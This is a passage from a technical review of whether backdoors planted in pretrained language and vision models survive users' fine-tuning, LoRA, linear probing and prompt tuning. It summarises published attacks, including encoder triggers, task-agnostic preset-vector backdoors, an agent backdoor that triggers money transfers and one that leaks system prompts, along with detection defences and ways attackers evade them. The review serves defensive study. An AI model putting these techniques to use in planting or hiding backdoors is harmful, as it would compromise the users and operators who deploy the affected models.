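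All three are lower than the 77.63% that Zhao and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that some forms of low-rank tuning erase more than full fine-tuning does, because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs and the two studies started from different poisoned models. A fair comparison would require training with both methods from the same poisoned model and reporting every run.

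They also trained plain LoRA themselves in at least one experiment, on LLaMA with "mn" and SST-2. The ASR stayed near its maximum unless they multiplied the trained update by a large factor afterwards. They used the experiment to support a spectral theory of why LoRA forgets so little, and to support RoRA, a modified LoRA based on that theory. In this comparison, it is a small independent check on one of the copied LoRA figures.

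### The claim these results support

Parameter-efficient tuning nearly always preserves backdoors triggered by an inserted word or sentence, except with P-tuning v2 and in a few results with LoRA variants. Full fine-tuning sometimes reduces the attack success rate (ASR) of these backdoors to a low level. Neither paper ran a retuning test, so some backdoors with a low ASR may only be suppressed.

The results do not justify treating full fine-tuning as a defence. After full fine-tuning, RoBERTa's backdoor had almost stopped working, but Vicuna's still worked nearly every time. A user who doesn't know the trigger could not tell from clean accuracy whether the backdoor still worked, because Vicuna's clean accuracy was 94.18% even with a working backdoor.

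Other research groups report similar results, though they rarely test both regimes. In the tests by Li, Liu and colleagues described in the previous section, training adapters or LoRA on clean data left task-agnostic backdoors almost intact, which is good independent support for the claim about parameter-efficient tuning. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model containing a BadNets-style backdoor on clean SST-2 data, and the ASR fell from 100% to 70%. They mainly updated all parameters, so full fine-tuning seems to have weakened this backdoor too without removing it.

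### Newer and larger models

In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested LoRA on Vicuna and the newer models LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. The paper has the same first author and uses the same attacks as the five-way comparison, so it extends that work rather than testing it independently. With the word and sentence triggers, the ASR after LoRA was between 82% and 100% on SST-2, CR and AG's News, a set of news stories in four topics. On a summarization task with Qwen2.5, it was 95.62%.

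The same paper tests Qwen2.5 at several sizes, using "mn" and SST-2. After LoRA, the ASR was 98.68% with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.39% with 3 billion and 100% with 14 billion. The 7-billion results may be a copying error, because they are identical to those for LLaMA3 elsewhere in the paper, including the clean accuracy, and differ from the other figures for Qwen2.5. The 14-billion result suggests that LoRA doesn't start to erase backdoors as models grow, at least up to that size. But the poisoned models in these tests received only parameter-efficient tuning, so the tests don't show whether full fine-tuning would have erased the backdoors more effectively.

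The grammatical trigger was a clear exception. On SST-2 and CR, its ASR was only 17–25% after LoRA, compared with 71–97% for the older models in the five-way comparison. Much of this was probably ordinary misclassification, because the ASR was still 9–17% after Zhao, Wu and colleagues applied their defence. On AG's News, the same trigger had an ASR of 78–95% after LoRA. Users therefore can't assume that LoRA will preserve every backdoor or that full fine-tuning will remove one.

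Tests of other kinds of backdoor show a similar spread, although they don't compare full and parameter-efficient tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack whose trigger is the length of the input. One version makes a model reveal its system prompt, the instructions an operator gives it before a user's conversation begins. After fine-tuning on AG's News, an unrelated task, the ASR fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started clean.

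In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the backdoor makes a model reproduce the user's fine-tuning data when the attacker enters a special instruction. As the user's training increased from one epoch to ten, the extracted text matched the real data more closely. The paper attributes this to the special instruction being unlike anything in the user's data, so clean training does little to change the model's response to it. But longer training also makes a model memorise more of its data, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean a stronger backdoor.

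Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that could use tools such as a banking system. The backdoors made the model take harmful actions, such as transferring money when an internet address from a certain range appeared. The researchers then trained the model on a second backdoor with a known trigger, as a defender might do to try to overwrite an unknown one. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original still worked fully or partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

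The new data in these experiments contain a trigger of their own, so this isn't clean fine-tuning. The experiments used both full fine-tuning and LoRA but weren't designed to compare them. They do show that training a larger model on something new can leave many backdoors working, which also fits the BERT result with two triggers. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors in the same model, the later training erased only about 36% of them.

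## Linear probing and frozen backbones

Linear probing trains a new classifier without changing any pretrained weights, whereas full fine-tuning changes all of them. The backbone therefore responds to the trigger exactly as it did when the attacker released it. The attack can still fail, but only if the new classifier, which the attacker has never seen, does not map that response to the output the attacker intended.

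Most experiments on frozen backbones use image encoders, networks that turn an image into a feature vector. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes them as general-purpose feature extractors.

### From a fixed feature to a fixed label

The argument that linear probing preserves a backdoor has three premises. First, the user doesn't change the backbone f. Second, the attacker has trained f to give every triggered input x\* nearly the same feature vector, so that f(x\*) ≈ r. Third, the classifier g receives nothing but that vector:

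g(x) = C f(x) + b

So g(x\*) ≈ C r + b for every triggered input. Unless r lies very close to a boundary between two classes, all triggered inputs get the same label. More clean training data doesn't prevent this, because it only changes C and b, and any C and b give r a single label.

How near is "nearly"? Let k be the label of r, and let c_j be the row of C that produces the score for class j. A triggered input is certain to get label k if its feature vector lies closer to r than

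m = the smallest value, over all other classes j, of [(c_k − c_j)·r + b_k − b_j] / ‖c_k − c_j‖

This is the distance from r to the nearest class boundary.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, made the same argument for deeper classifiers. According to their lemma, if the user freezes every layer up to the one that holds the backdoor, and the target class is among the user's classes, the trigger will probably work no matter how training changes the later layers. The proof assumes that similar vectors at the frozen layer lead to similar outputs. This assumption is safe when the vectors are almost identical, but a deep classifier can separate vectors that are merely close.

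A two-dimensional example shows what happens when the trigger moves the features only part of the way. Suppose C is the identity matrix and b is zero, so the label is whichever coordinate is larger. The attacker's vector is r = (3, 0), which gets label 1, and a clean image has the feature vector (0, 2), which gets label 2. If the trigger moves the image a fraction a of the way to r, the feature vector becomes

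(1 − a)(0, 2) + a(3, 0) = (3a, 2 − 2a)

The label flips when 3a > 2 − 2a, or a > 0.4. A trigger that moves the features 30% of the way therefore leaves the label unchanged, while one that moves them 50% of the way flips it on every such image.

The threshold depends on the length of r. If r were (30, 0), the label would flip at about a = 0.06. The threshold also depends on the classifier. With the original r, if training gave the first coordinate a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the label would flip only above a = 0.87. With a weight of zero, it would not flip for any a below 1.

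### Which label the trigger produces

The attacker chooses r, but the user's training decides which label r gets. The attack in *BadEncoder* handles this by making r the feature vector of a real image from the target class, such as a photograph of a truck found online. This reference image doesn't have to come from the user's data. The attacker then modifies a clean encoder to minimise

L = L0 + λ1 L1 + λ2 L2

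The loss L0 falls as the features of triggered images become more similar to those of the reference image. L1 keeps the reference image's features close to those the clean encoder produced, and L2 does the same for ordinary images. If the reference image shows a truck and the user's classifier learns to recognise trucks, it will probably label both the reference image and the triggered images "truck".

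In the main tests, the encoder was a small network trained without labels on CIFAR-10 or STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of the image. For each of three other datasets, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a classifier with two hidden layers on its features, so the backbone was frozen but the method was not strictly linear probing. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 95.0% and 99.7% in all six pairings of encoder and task. Classifiers built on the clean encoder gave the target label to between 1.7% and 46.1% of triggered images. The highest baseline was on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs where the target digit is the most common. Even there, the ASR corrected for the baseline was above 95%. The attack also worked on encoders that Google and OpenAI had published.

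The result depended heavily on the reference image. With STL10 as the user's task and "truck" as the target, the researchers tried three photographs of trucks:

| Reference image | ASR |
|---|---|
| Truck 0, which the user's classifier labelled correctly | 99.73% |
| Truck 1, which it labelled wrongly | 11.64% |
| Truck 2, which it labelled wrongly | 0.23% |
| All three together | 99.24% |

The 0.23% ASR suggests that the trigger was still moving nearly every image, but into some class other than truck. A classifier built on the clean encoder labelled 10.38% of triggered images as trucks, so a trigger with no effect would have left the ASR near 10%.

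The same reading may explain a result from Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They ran the attack's published code on an STL10 encoder, trained only a classifier for CIFAR-10, and measured an ASR of 0.2%. The original paper reports 98.51% for the same pairing, against a clean baseline of 12.30%. Sha and colleagues conclude that the attack is unstable across datasets. The most likely cause is that their classifier put the reference image in the wrong class, although they don't investigate this. A user who saw only the 0.2% would wrongly think the classifier was safe.

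A user's task may also have no truck class. The classifier still gives the vector r some label, but not the one the attacker wanted. Attackers who have several likely tasks in mind can plant a separate trigger for each. In *BadEncoder*, a single encoder with three triggers reached an ASR of 93.4% on traffic signs and 100% on both SVHN and STL10.

### When the trigger moves the features only part of the way

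An attacker who can only poison data has less control over r. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a small coloured patch on about 650 photographs of one class, or 0.5% of an unlabelled training set with 100 classes. They then trained encoders on this set with MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, which all train the encoder to give similar features to two random crops of an image. They suspect that the patch makes the features easy to match because it looks the same in both crops, so the encoder learns to detect it and associates it with the class it always appears with.

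They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features, using clean labelled images. They then counted how many of the 4,950 test images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class when the patch was present. The table gives those counts as percentages, averaged over ten pairs of target class and patch.

| Training method | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder, classifier trained on 1% of labels | Poisoned encoder, classifier trained on 10% of labels |
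|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 0.5% or less | 9% | 12% |
| BYOL | 0.3% | 29% | 38% |
| MSF | 0.3% | 17% | 30% |

These label flip rates are far below those of *BadEncoder*, as the two-dimensional example predicts for a trigger that moves only some images across the boundary. They also vary widely between target classes, from 6% to 74% with BYOL and 1% of the labels.

Training the classifier on ten times as many clean labels made the backdoor stronger. Extra clean data can't change how a frozen backbone responds to the patch, but it can help the classifier recognise the target class better, and the patched images have features that resemble that class.

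The label flip rate can also leave out much of the damage. In one MSF experiment, only 14 patched images received the target label, "Rottweiler", but accuracy on patched images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for a clean encoder, so the patch had pushed many images into other wrong classes. These may have been other dog breeds, since in a MoCo v2 test with 1,000 classes, the five classes that gained the most patched images were all dog breeds, including the Rottweiler. The patch seems to have moved images towards dogs in general, and the classifier then divided them among the breeds.

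For one method, masked autoencoders (MAE), Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model because MAE's features work poorly with a linear classifier. The patch then sent only 82 images to the target class on average, compared with 13 for a clean model. Fine-tuning may have erased the backdoor, or the backdoor may never have formed because MAE doesn't train on pairs of crops. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

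### Features that clean images barely use

The earliest transfer experiment shows a different weakness of frozen backdoors. Gu and colleagues adapted their American traffic-sign detector to Swedish signs while keeping the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, frozen. The neurons in the last frozen layer that had responded only to the trigger also fired on triggered Swedish signs. The frozen part of the backdoor survived completely, yet the trigger lowered accuracy by only 13 points.

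The way a classifier learns probably explains the weak effect. For a linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

gradient with respect to C = the average over training images of (p − y) f(x)ᵀ

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of f(x) multiplies the gradient for its own column of C. If a neuron is zero on every clean image, its column gets no gradient and keeps its random starting values, although weight decay, if used, shrinks them towards zero. When the trigger later switches the neuron on, those random weights add arbitrary amounts to the class scores. Some predictions change, but the classifier has not learned to map that neuron to a particular class.

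*BadEncoder* avoids this problem because clean images of the target class have features similar to r, so the classifier learns from the user's own data to give r the label that the attacker wants. Attacks that tie the trigger to an arbitrary preset vector lack this similarity to a chosen class, which is one reason why the class they hit can change from one training run to the next.

Gu and colleagues also amplified the trigger neurons, which strengthened the effect, much as a longer r lowers the threshold in the two-dimensional example. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1% with a factor of 20 and to 30.8% with a factor of 100. The "25% on average" in the paper's abstract comes from the factor of 20. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% and 59.4% respectively, so the trigger neurons can't have been entirely inactive on clean images.

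The trigger reduced accuracy on warning signs even in a network that was never backdoored, by 17.3 points compared with 22.6 in the backdoored network, so the backdoor doesn't explain all of the damage.

### Freezing some layers and training the rest

Many users freeze the early layers and train the later ones. In 2019, Yao and colleagues noted that Google's and Facebook's tutorials both recommended training only the last layer. Their attack exploits this advice. The attacker temporarily adds the target class to the pretrained model, then optimises the trigger and the weights so that triggered images look like the target class at a chosen layer, K_t. Before release, the attacker restores the original output layer. The published model has no label for the target class, so testing its outputs doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger starts working when a user adds that class and trains on it.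 The attacker can also recommend, in the release notes, that users freeze every layer up to K_t.

The attack almost always succeeded when users followed the advice and the attacker had 45 to 50 images of the target. In a 16-layer face-recognition network, Yao and colleagues set K_t to 14 or 15 and froze the first 14 or 15 layers, always keeping K_t within the frozen layers. The ASR was 100% in every combination. It was also 100% for traffic signs and 96.6% for handwritten digits. With a single image, the average ASR was 92.4% for faces but only 46.6% for digits.

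When the backdoor was at layer 14 (K_t = 14), the attack success rate (ASR) dropped to 0% if the user tuned any earlier layer. The features at layer 14 depend on all the layers before it, and clean training does nothing to keep the features of triggered images close to those of the target class. However, several backdoors in the five-way comparison survived full fine-tuning, so this result doesn't apply to every attack.

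An attacker would therefore want to put the backdoor in the earliest possible layer, where more users will leave it frozen. Yao and colleagues found that moving K_t before the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one greatly reduced the ASR, because the early layers of these networks have very large outputs (around 25,000 numbers in the face model) and the optimisation often failed to converge. They suggest that an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

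A user can exploit this limit by training more layers than the publisher recommends. This was the only one of the four defences Yao and colleagues tested that worked, but it could lower accuracy on clean inputs. Small datasets make that problem worse. Their iris-recognition task had only 16 images per person, so they trained just the last layer.

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) also assumes an attacker who knows which layers the user will freeze. As an extra precaution, the attacker builds the backdoor from neurons whose weights would barely change during retraining on clean data. Unfreezing a few more layers may do less to remove such a backdoor.

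### Unfreezing the whole encoder

Sha and colleagues tested whether the *BadEncoder* backdoor survives fine-tuning of the whole model. They adapted an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 to STL10 in two ways, with the same learning rate. The ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the classifier, but 12.7% after a single epoch of training the whole model. A clean encoder gives about 10% on this task, so the backdoor had almost no visible effect left. They call this a "zero-cost" defence because many users already fine-tune the whole encoder for better accuracy. For the harder cases, where someone deploys a backdoored classifier on its original task, they propose a special learning-rate schedule.

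They ran no retuning test on the encoder, so the backdoor may have been suppressed rather than gone.

Other comparisons show the same pattern. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reported that end-to-end fine-tuning virtually eliminates this kind of inherited backdoor, while an attack designed for frozen layers stays effective. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment similar to Gu and colleagues', in which a user fine-tunes a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly during fine-tuning, and one the attacker wrote directly into the weights disappeared after one epoch.

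*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested Yao and colleagues' attack on a ResNet-50 image classifier that the user fine-tuned in full on aerial photographs. The attack success rate was 2.3%, about what chance would give with 45 classes. Full fine-tuning may have erased the backdoor, but a badly planted backdoor would produce the same figure. Jin and colleagues also simulated the user's training in advance to build an attack that survives full fine-tuning.

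Ordinary fine-tuning can also fail to remove a backdoor. The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) targets CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. After three epochs of fine-tuning on 30,000 clean photographs, the average ASR was still 94.17%. The attack, the encoder and the training all differ from those of Sha and colleagues, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

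### Checking an encoder that stays frozen

Users with little data or computing power may have to keep the encoder frozen, in which case they must detect the backdoor because they can't train it away. Two common scanners did poorly in *BadEncoder*. Neural Cleanse gave the three backdoored classifiers scores of 1.25, 1.34 and 1.94, all below its cutoff of 2 for flagging a backdoor. MNTD, which trains a detector on hundreds of clean and backdoored models, was right 50% of the time on downstream classifiers and 52% on encoders, about the same as guessing.

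A user can instead screen each image as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) does this for encoders from untrusted third parties, using a difference in how the encoder's attention behaves on triggered and clean images. It needs no examples of the attack, and in its tests it lowered the ASR while preserving clean accuracy. However, the backdoor stays in the weights, so any triggered image that the filter misses can still activate it.

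## Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning freeze the pretrained weights, as linear probing does, but they put trained vectors in front of the user's input. In linear probing, the classifier receives exactly the features f(x\*) that the attacker prepared for a triggered input x\*. With a trained prompt P, the frozen model instead computes f([P; x\*]), and the attacker has never seen P. The backdoor will probably survive because all the weights that encode it are still there, but this is no longer guaranteed, since the prompt can change the features.

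### How a prompt steers a frozen model

The language models in these experiments are transformers, which pass information between words through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, position i takes a weighted average of what the positions it can read have to offer:

output_i = the sum over j of a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (the sum over k of exp(s_ik))

Here v_j is the vector that position j contributes, and s_ij is a score for how relevant position j is to position i. The frozen weights compute both from the current activations. Each prompt vector adds a term to the sum, so training the prompt can change the averages, and therefore the model's answer, without changing any weights.

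In the first layer, the trigger's vector and attention score stay as the attacker left them, because they depend only on the words and the frozen weights. There, a prompt can change only the trigger's share of the total attention weight. Suppose exp(s), where s is the attention score, is 60 for the trigger and totals 40 for all the other words, so the trigger gets 60% of the weight. If the prompt vectors add another 100, the trigger's share falls to 30%, but it still outweighs the other words by 60 to 40. In later layers, the prompt can also change the trigger's score and vector, because the activations entering those layers already contain the prompt's contribution.

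A smaller share may keep the triggered input from being classified as the attacker intended, or it may make no difference. Training on clean data doesn't reward weakening the backdoor or preserving it, so any weakening is a side effect of fitting the prompt to the user's task.

Prefix tuning leaves more room for such side effects because it adds trained vectors at every layer. In RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, five prompt vectors at the input contain 5,120 numbers. A prefix of the same length usually has two vectors per position in each layer, one used to compute the attention scores and one included in the weighted average, for a total of 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers.

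### P-tuning v1 and v2

The five-way comparison by Zhao and colleagues included both designs, P-tuning v1 (vectors in the input) and P-tuning v2 (vectors at every layer). The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR), as a percentage, over the three triggers on SST-2. The attacker had either a proxy dataset or the user's own dataset.

| Model | Attacker's data | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
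|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Proxy | 90.43 | 58.83 |
| BERT-large | Proxy | 95.53 | 91.65 |
| RoBERTa-large | User's dataset | 96.76 | 90.73 |
| BERT-large | User's dataset | 95.00 | 97.14 |

Only the first row shows a large gap. Most of it comes from the trigger "mn", whose ASR was 99.96% after P-tuning v1 and 43.78% after P-tuning v2. Clean accuracy was 93.97% with v1 and 94.69% with v2, so a worse classifier doesn't explain the weaker backdoor. On BERT the gap is small, and it reversed when the attacker had the user's dataset.

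On the customer reviews in CR, the ASR for BERT with the sentence trigger was 60.91% after P-tuning v1 and 31.18% after P-tuning v2, close to the 27.72% after full fine-tuning. So a prefix can weaken a backdoor about as much as retraining every weight does, and even a few vectors at the input can weaken one considerably. Plain prompt tuning left the ASR at 95.22%, but clean accuracy was only 80.30%, compared with 88.68% for P-tuning v1. The backdoor may have seemed durable under prompt tuning partly because the prompt hadn't learned much.

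Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the number of trained parameters, since more parameters allow more forgetting. Their own tests only partly support this, because the ASR stayed stable when they increased the number of prompt vectors in P-tuning v1 or the size of the small network that generates them. The position of the vectors may therefore matter more than their number, because a prefix can dilute the trigger's influence at every layer. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which varied between regimes and which Zhao and colleagues single out as the one setting that might noticeably affect the ASR.

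"Forgetting" is also a misleading word here, because training doesn't change the backbone. A prefix that stops the trigger from working only suppresses the backdoor, and removing the prefix restores the model exactly as the attacker released it. If a company serves ten tasks from one frozen backbone, the same trigger could fail in one task and work in the other nine.

Zhao and colleagues report no P-tuning v2 results for the 7-billion-parameter models. With "mn" as the trigger on SST-2, the ASR of these models after P-tuning v1 was 100% for LLaMA and Vicuna and 98.46% for MPT.

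### Triggers tied to the blank in a template

Many users prompt a model with ordinary words instead of trained vectors. To classify a film review, they might add "It was ___." and have the model fill the blank with "good" or "bad". The classification then depends on the model's output vector at the blank, which an attacker can target without knowing the task.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, built such an attack, called BToP. They trained RoBERTa-large on 30,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles to keep filling blanks correctly, but to produce a preset vector at the blank whenever one of six rare tokens, such as "cf", appeared. Any two of the vectors were at right angles or pointed in opposite directions, to make them more likely to map to different labels. They then adapted the model to six tasks, including sentiment,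 fake news and hate speech. The ASR was between 98.1% and 100%.

This ASR is defined more loosely than usual. An input counts as a success if any of the six triggers changes a correct answer. For example, if one trigger always produces "good" and another always produces "bad", each changes the correct answers on only half of a balanced test set, but the ASR is 100%.

Xu and colleagues didn't report how often the same six tokens flip a clean model, but they did test random phrases on clean models. Three random three-word phrases flipped between 4% and 21% of inputs, far below the backdoor's rate. Sets of five-token phrases found by search, many of them scraps of web pages such as "Code Videos Replay", flipped about 50% on average without any backdoor. More training examples weakened these phrases but not the planted triggers.

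Xu and colleagues tested BToP with handwritten templates and updated the whole language model, which is a form of full fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show whether the backdoor survives soft prompt tuning, in which the prompt is a set of trained vectors. Their downstream training was also very light, with 16 examples per class for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 for most tasks. The attack success rate held up with 128 examples per class, but that is still a small dataset.

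### Task-agnostic backdoors under soft prompts

*LMSanitator* fills this gap by testing BToP and two other task-agnostic attacks, NeuBA and POR, on BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), answering yes/no questions, sorting news, rating reviews and detecting two kinds of spam. The paper counted an attack as successful if any of six triggers worked.

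BToP's ASR was above 99% in 20 of 24 settings under input-only P-tuning. The other four settings, all on one email spam dataset, had an ASR between 76% and 92%. Some of the perfect scores mean little, because the RTE classifiers were only 55–68% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%. The news results are more convincing, with clean accuracy of 87–89% and an ASR of at least 99.7%.

NeuBA and POR were less effective under P-tuning v2. Their ASR was 99% or higher in 19 of 48 settings and as low as 11% in one. *LMSanitator* concludes that P-tuning is more vulnerable than P-tuning v2, but the two methods faced different attacks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tuning method from that of the attack. BToP targets the blank, which P-tuning uses for its answer, while NeuBA and POR target the vector for the whole input, which P-tuning v2 passes to a classifier.

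The variation between tasks is more informative. With NeuBA on BERT-large, the ASR was 99.96% on news, 59.78% on email spam and 11.11% on RTE. If the same poisoned BERT was used for all the tasks, as the set-up suggests, they differed only in the prefix, the classifier and the inputs. Where the attack failed, triggered outputs were no longer closer to the preset vector than clean outputs were, so the trained prefix vectors had probably moved the triggered outputs away from it.

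A backdoor can also have a low overall ASR and still work very well in one direction. POR on BERT-large had an ASR of 21.62% on text-message spam, but 52.40% when the rates for spam and legitimate messages were weighted equally. Since spam made up only about 13% of the messages, these figures imply that the triggers made the model classify more than 90% of spam as legitimate, which is what a spammer needs, and at most about 10% of legitimate messages as spam.

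*LMSanitator* also varied the amount of clean training data, using POR on RoBERTa-base and news stories. As the training set grew, the ASR fell under full fine-tuning but stayed high under prompt tuning. The paper describes prompt-tuned models as "immune to catastrophic forgetting", which is true of the frozen weights but too strong for attack success, given the results for NeuBA.

### Using the frozen weights against the attacker

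A frozen backbone also gives the defender a stable target, because the preset vectors of a task-agnostic backdoor usually stay in place. The defence *LMSanitator* finds these vectors once and then checks for them.

To search, the defender inserts a few trainable vectors into about 2,000 clean sentences and runs the sentences through the frozen model. Training pushes the inserted vectors to act like a real trigger, which moves the output far from its normal value and makes the outputs for different sentences nearly identical. The defender repeats the search many times, penalizing output vectors that were already found. Searching for output vectors is easier than searching for trigger words because training can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a vector.

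Once the task's prompt is in use, the defender compares only the signs of the output vector with those of each vector found. For a model of width 768, the defence flags an input if more than 80% of the signs (at least 615) match. It then deletes words from the input, one stretch at a time, until the match disappears, and classifies what is left. If the signs of clean outputs were random, the chance of a false alarm would be about 10⁻⁶⁶. The signs aren't random, but even if each had a 75% chance of matching, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.05%.

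The researchers tested the search on 960 models, half of them backdoored, and it classified 92.8% correctly. It was weaker on RoBERTa-large, where it missed 11 of 30 NeuBA backdoors. On two backdoored models that NeuBA's creators had published on Hugging Face, it found 11 of the 12 planted vectors.

With the monitor running, the ASR fell below 5% in 50 of the 72 settings and below 1% in 40. These figures somewhat overstate the monitor's performance because, before testing it, the researchers added any planted vectors that the search had missed. They argue that a real attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had found. But an attacker who can query the system could try each trigger and keep the one that still works.

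An attacker who expects this defence can train the model to scatter its triggered outputs. With one setting of POR, detection fell from 100% to 50% while the ASR was still 78%. At a slightly stronger setting, detection fell to 3%, but the ASR dropped to 41%, and a given trigger produced its intended label only 18% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An attacker who evades the search this way therefore loses much of the control that the preset vector provided.

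The search also depends on the backdoor having a preset vector. For backdoors aimed at one task, Zhao and colleagues' random-label defence similarly relies on P-tuning v1 rarely erasing the trigger's effect. Filtering the text is less reliable. After Xu and colleagues removed every word whose removal made a sentence more predictable to another language model, BToP's ASR was still 87.9% on hate speech and 79.7% on film reviews.

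### Backdoors in the prompt itself

A trained prompt can also carry a backdoor to a clean backbone. In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a malicious service that takes a user's few training examples, starts from a clean language model and returns a backdoored prompt model. *LMSanitator* describes PPT, another 2022 attack, as also working only if the victim uses a prompt the attacker trained. Training a new prompt on a clean backbone avoids both attacks. Removing a bad prompt is enough only if the attacker did not change the backbone, and *BadPrompt*'s training objective covers the language model's weights as well as the prompt's. A user of such a service should therefore discard the returned model along with the prompt.

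## Why low-rank adaptation leaves backdoors in place

Unlike a trained prompt or prefix, LoRA changes the model's effective weights by adding an update sBA to a pretrained matrix W. Even so, backdoors triggered by a word or sentence had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 84% after LoRA in the five-way comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues, like most researchers who have written about why backdoors survive low-rank adaptation (LoRA), attribute it to the small number of trained parameters. Luong and Chen argue instead that LoRA's updates are too small relative to the pretrained weights and point in directions that don't help remove the backdoor. If Luong and Chen are right, users can keep a low rank and train differently, whereas if LoRA has too few parameters, they have to raise the rank or train every weight.

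### Too few parameters

The LoRA update sBAx depends on the layer's input x only through the r numbers in Ax, where r is the rank. In a layer of width 768 with rank 8, a change to x that is orthogonal to all eight rows of A leaves the update unchanged, so the layer responds to that change exactly as the poisoned matrix did. These changes form a 760-dimensional subspace. If the trigger shifts x within that subspace, LoRA can't alter the layer's response to the trigger.

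But a backdoor may need only one direction. Suppose the trigger adds a vector t to the layer's input. The update

ΔW = −W t tᵀ / ‖t‖²

makes (W + ΔW)t equal to zero and leaves the response to every input at right angles to t unchanged. This update has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA could cancel such a backdoor in that layer. Clean training just has no reason to find it, because clean inputs don't contain t, and the same is true of full fine-tuning. The parameter count can therefore affect how often clean training disturbs a backdoor by accident, but it doesn't make erasure impossible.

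In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) found that a poisoned RoBERTa's output for a triggered input stayed similar to the attacker's preset vector after parameter-efficient tuning but moved far from it after full fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to the number of neurons trained on clean data. But full fine-tuning may also change the weights more, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

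### The spectral explanation

A matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretching factors, and the largest is its spectral norm. Luong and Chen use these quantities to ask how large LoRA's update must be to outweigh a backdoor. The update has to favour the correct label strongly enough that the model still predicts it when the trigger is present, but it doesn't have to cancel the trigger's effect.

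Their analysis covers a single frozen linear classifier W with a trained update ΔW = BA, and it scales all inputs to length one. Let c be a vector with 1 for the correct label, −1 for the target label and 0 elsewhere. On a triggered input x\*, the correct label beats the target label by

M = c·(W x\*) + s c·(ΔW x\*)

The backdoor works when M is negative. The proposition is that M must be positive once s exceeds

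s\* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

The symbols have these meanings, with invented values for an example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ_pre | Spectral norm of the frozen matrix W | 20 |
| σ_Δ | Spectral norm of the update ΔW before scaling | 1 |
| ρ_bd | How strongly W favours the target label on a triggered input, as a share of the most its size allows | 0.5 |
| ρ_cl | How strongly ΔW favours the correct label on a clean input, as a share of the most its size allows | 0.3 |
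| ρ_tr | The most that adding the trigger can change the effect of ΔW, on the same scale | 0.1 |
| ρ_eff | ρ_cl − ρ_tr, which must be positive | 0.2 |

In this example, s\* = (0.5 / 0.2) × (20 / 1) = 50. The usual scale is α/r, where α is a setting the user chooses and r is the rank. Luong and Chen set α to 16, with rank 8 for BERT and RoBERTa and rank 16 for LLaMA, which gives scales of 2 and 1 respectively. The update would have to be 25 to 50 times larger to guarantee that the backdoor stops working.

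### A reversed inequality in the proof

The proof adds two lower bounds. The update contributes at least s ρ_eff ‖c‖ σ_Δ to M, because it favours the correct label by at least ρ_cl and the trigger reduces this by at most ρ_tr. The frozen matrix contributes at least −ρ_bd ‖c‖ σ_pre. The sum is positive when s > s\*.

The bound on the frozen matrix doesn't follow from the assumption behind it. As printed, assumption A1 reads

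c·(W x\*) ≤ −ρ_bd ‖c‖ σ_pre

A1 gives a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, but proving that an update overcomes the backdoor requires an upper bound. The appendix cites A1 but uses the inequality in the opposite direction.

In the example, with the common factor ‖c‖ left out, a frozen matrix that contributes −16 satisfies A1 with ρ_bd = 0.5, because −16 is below −10. At s = 60, which is above s\*, the update can add at most 60 × 0.2 × 1 = 12, so the total is at most −4 and the backdoor still works. The assumption as printed would even allow ρ_bd = 0.01 for the same backdoor, which would make s\* equal to 1.

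Without a limit on the backdoor's strength, the safe course is to assume the worst. A matrix with spectral norm 20 can contribute no less than −20 for an input of length one, so the guaranteed threshold is

σ_pre / (ρ_eff σ_Δ) = 20 / (0.2 × 1) = 100

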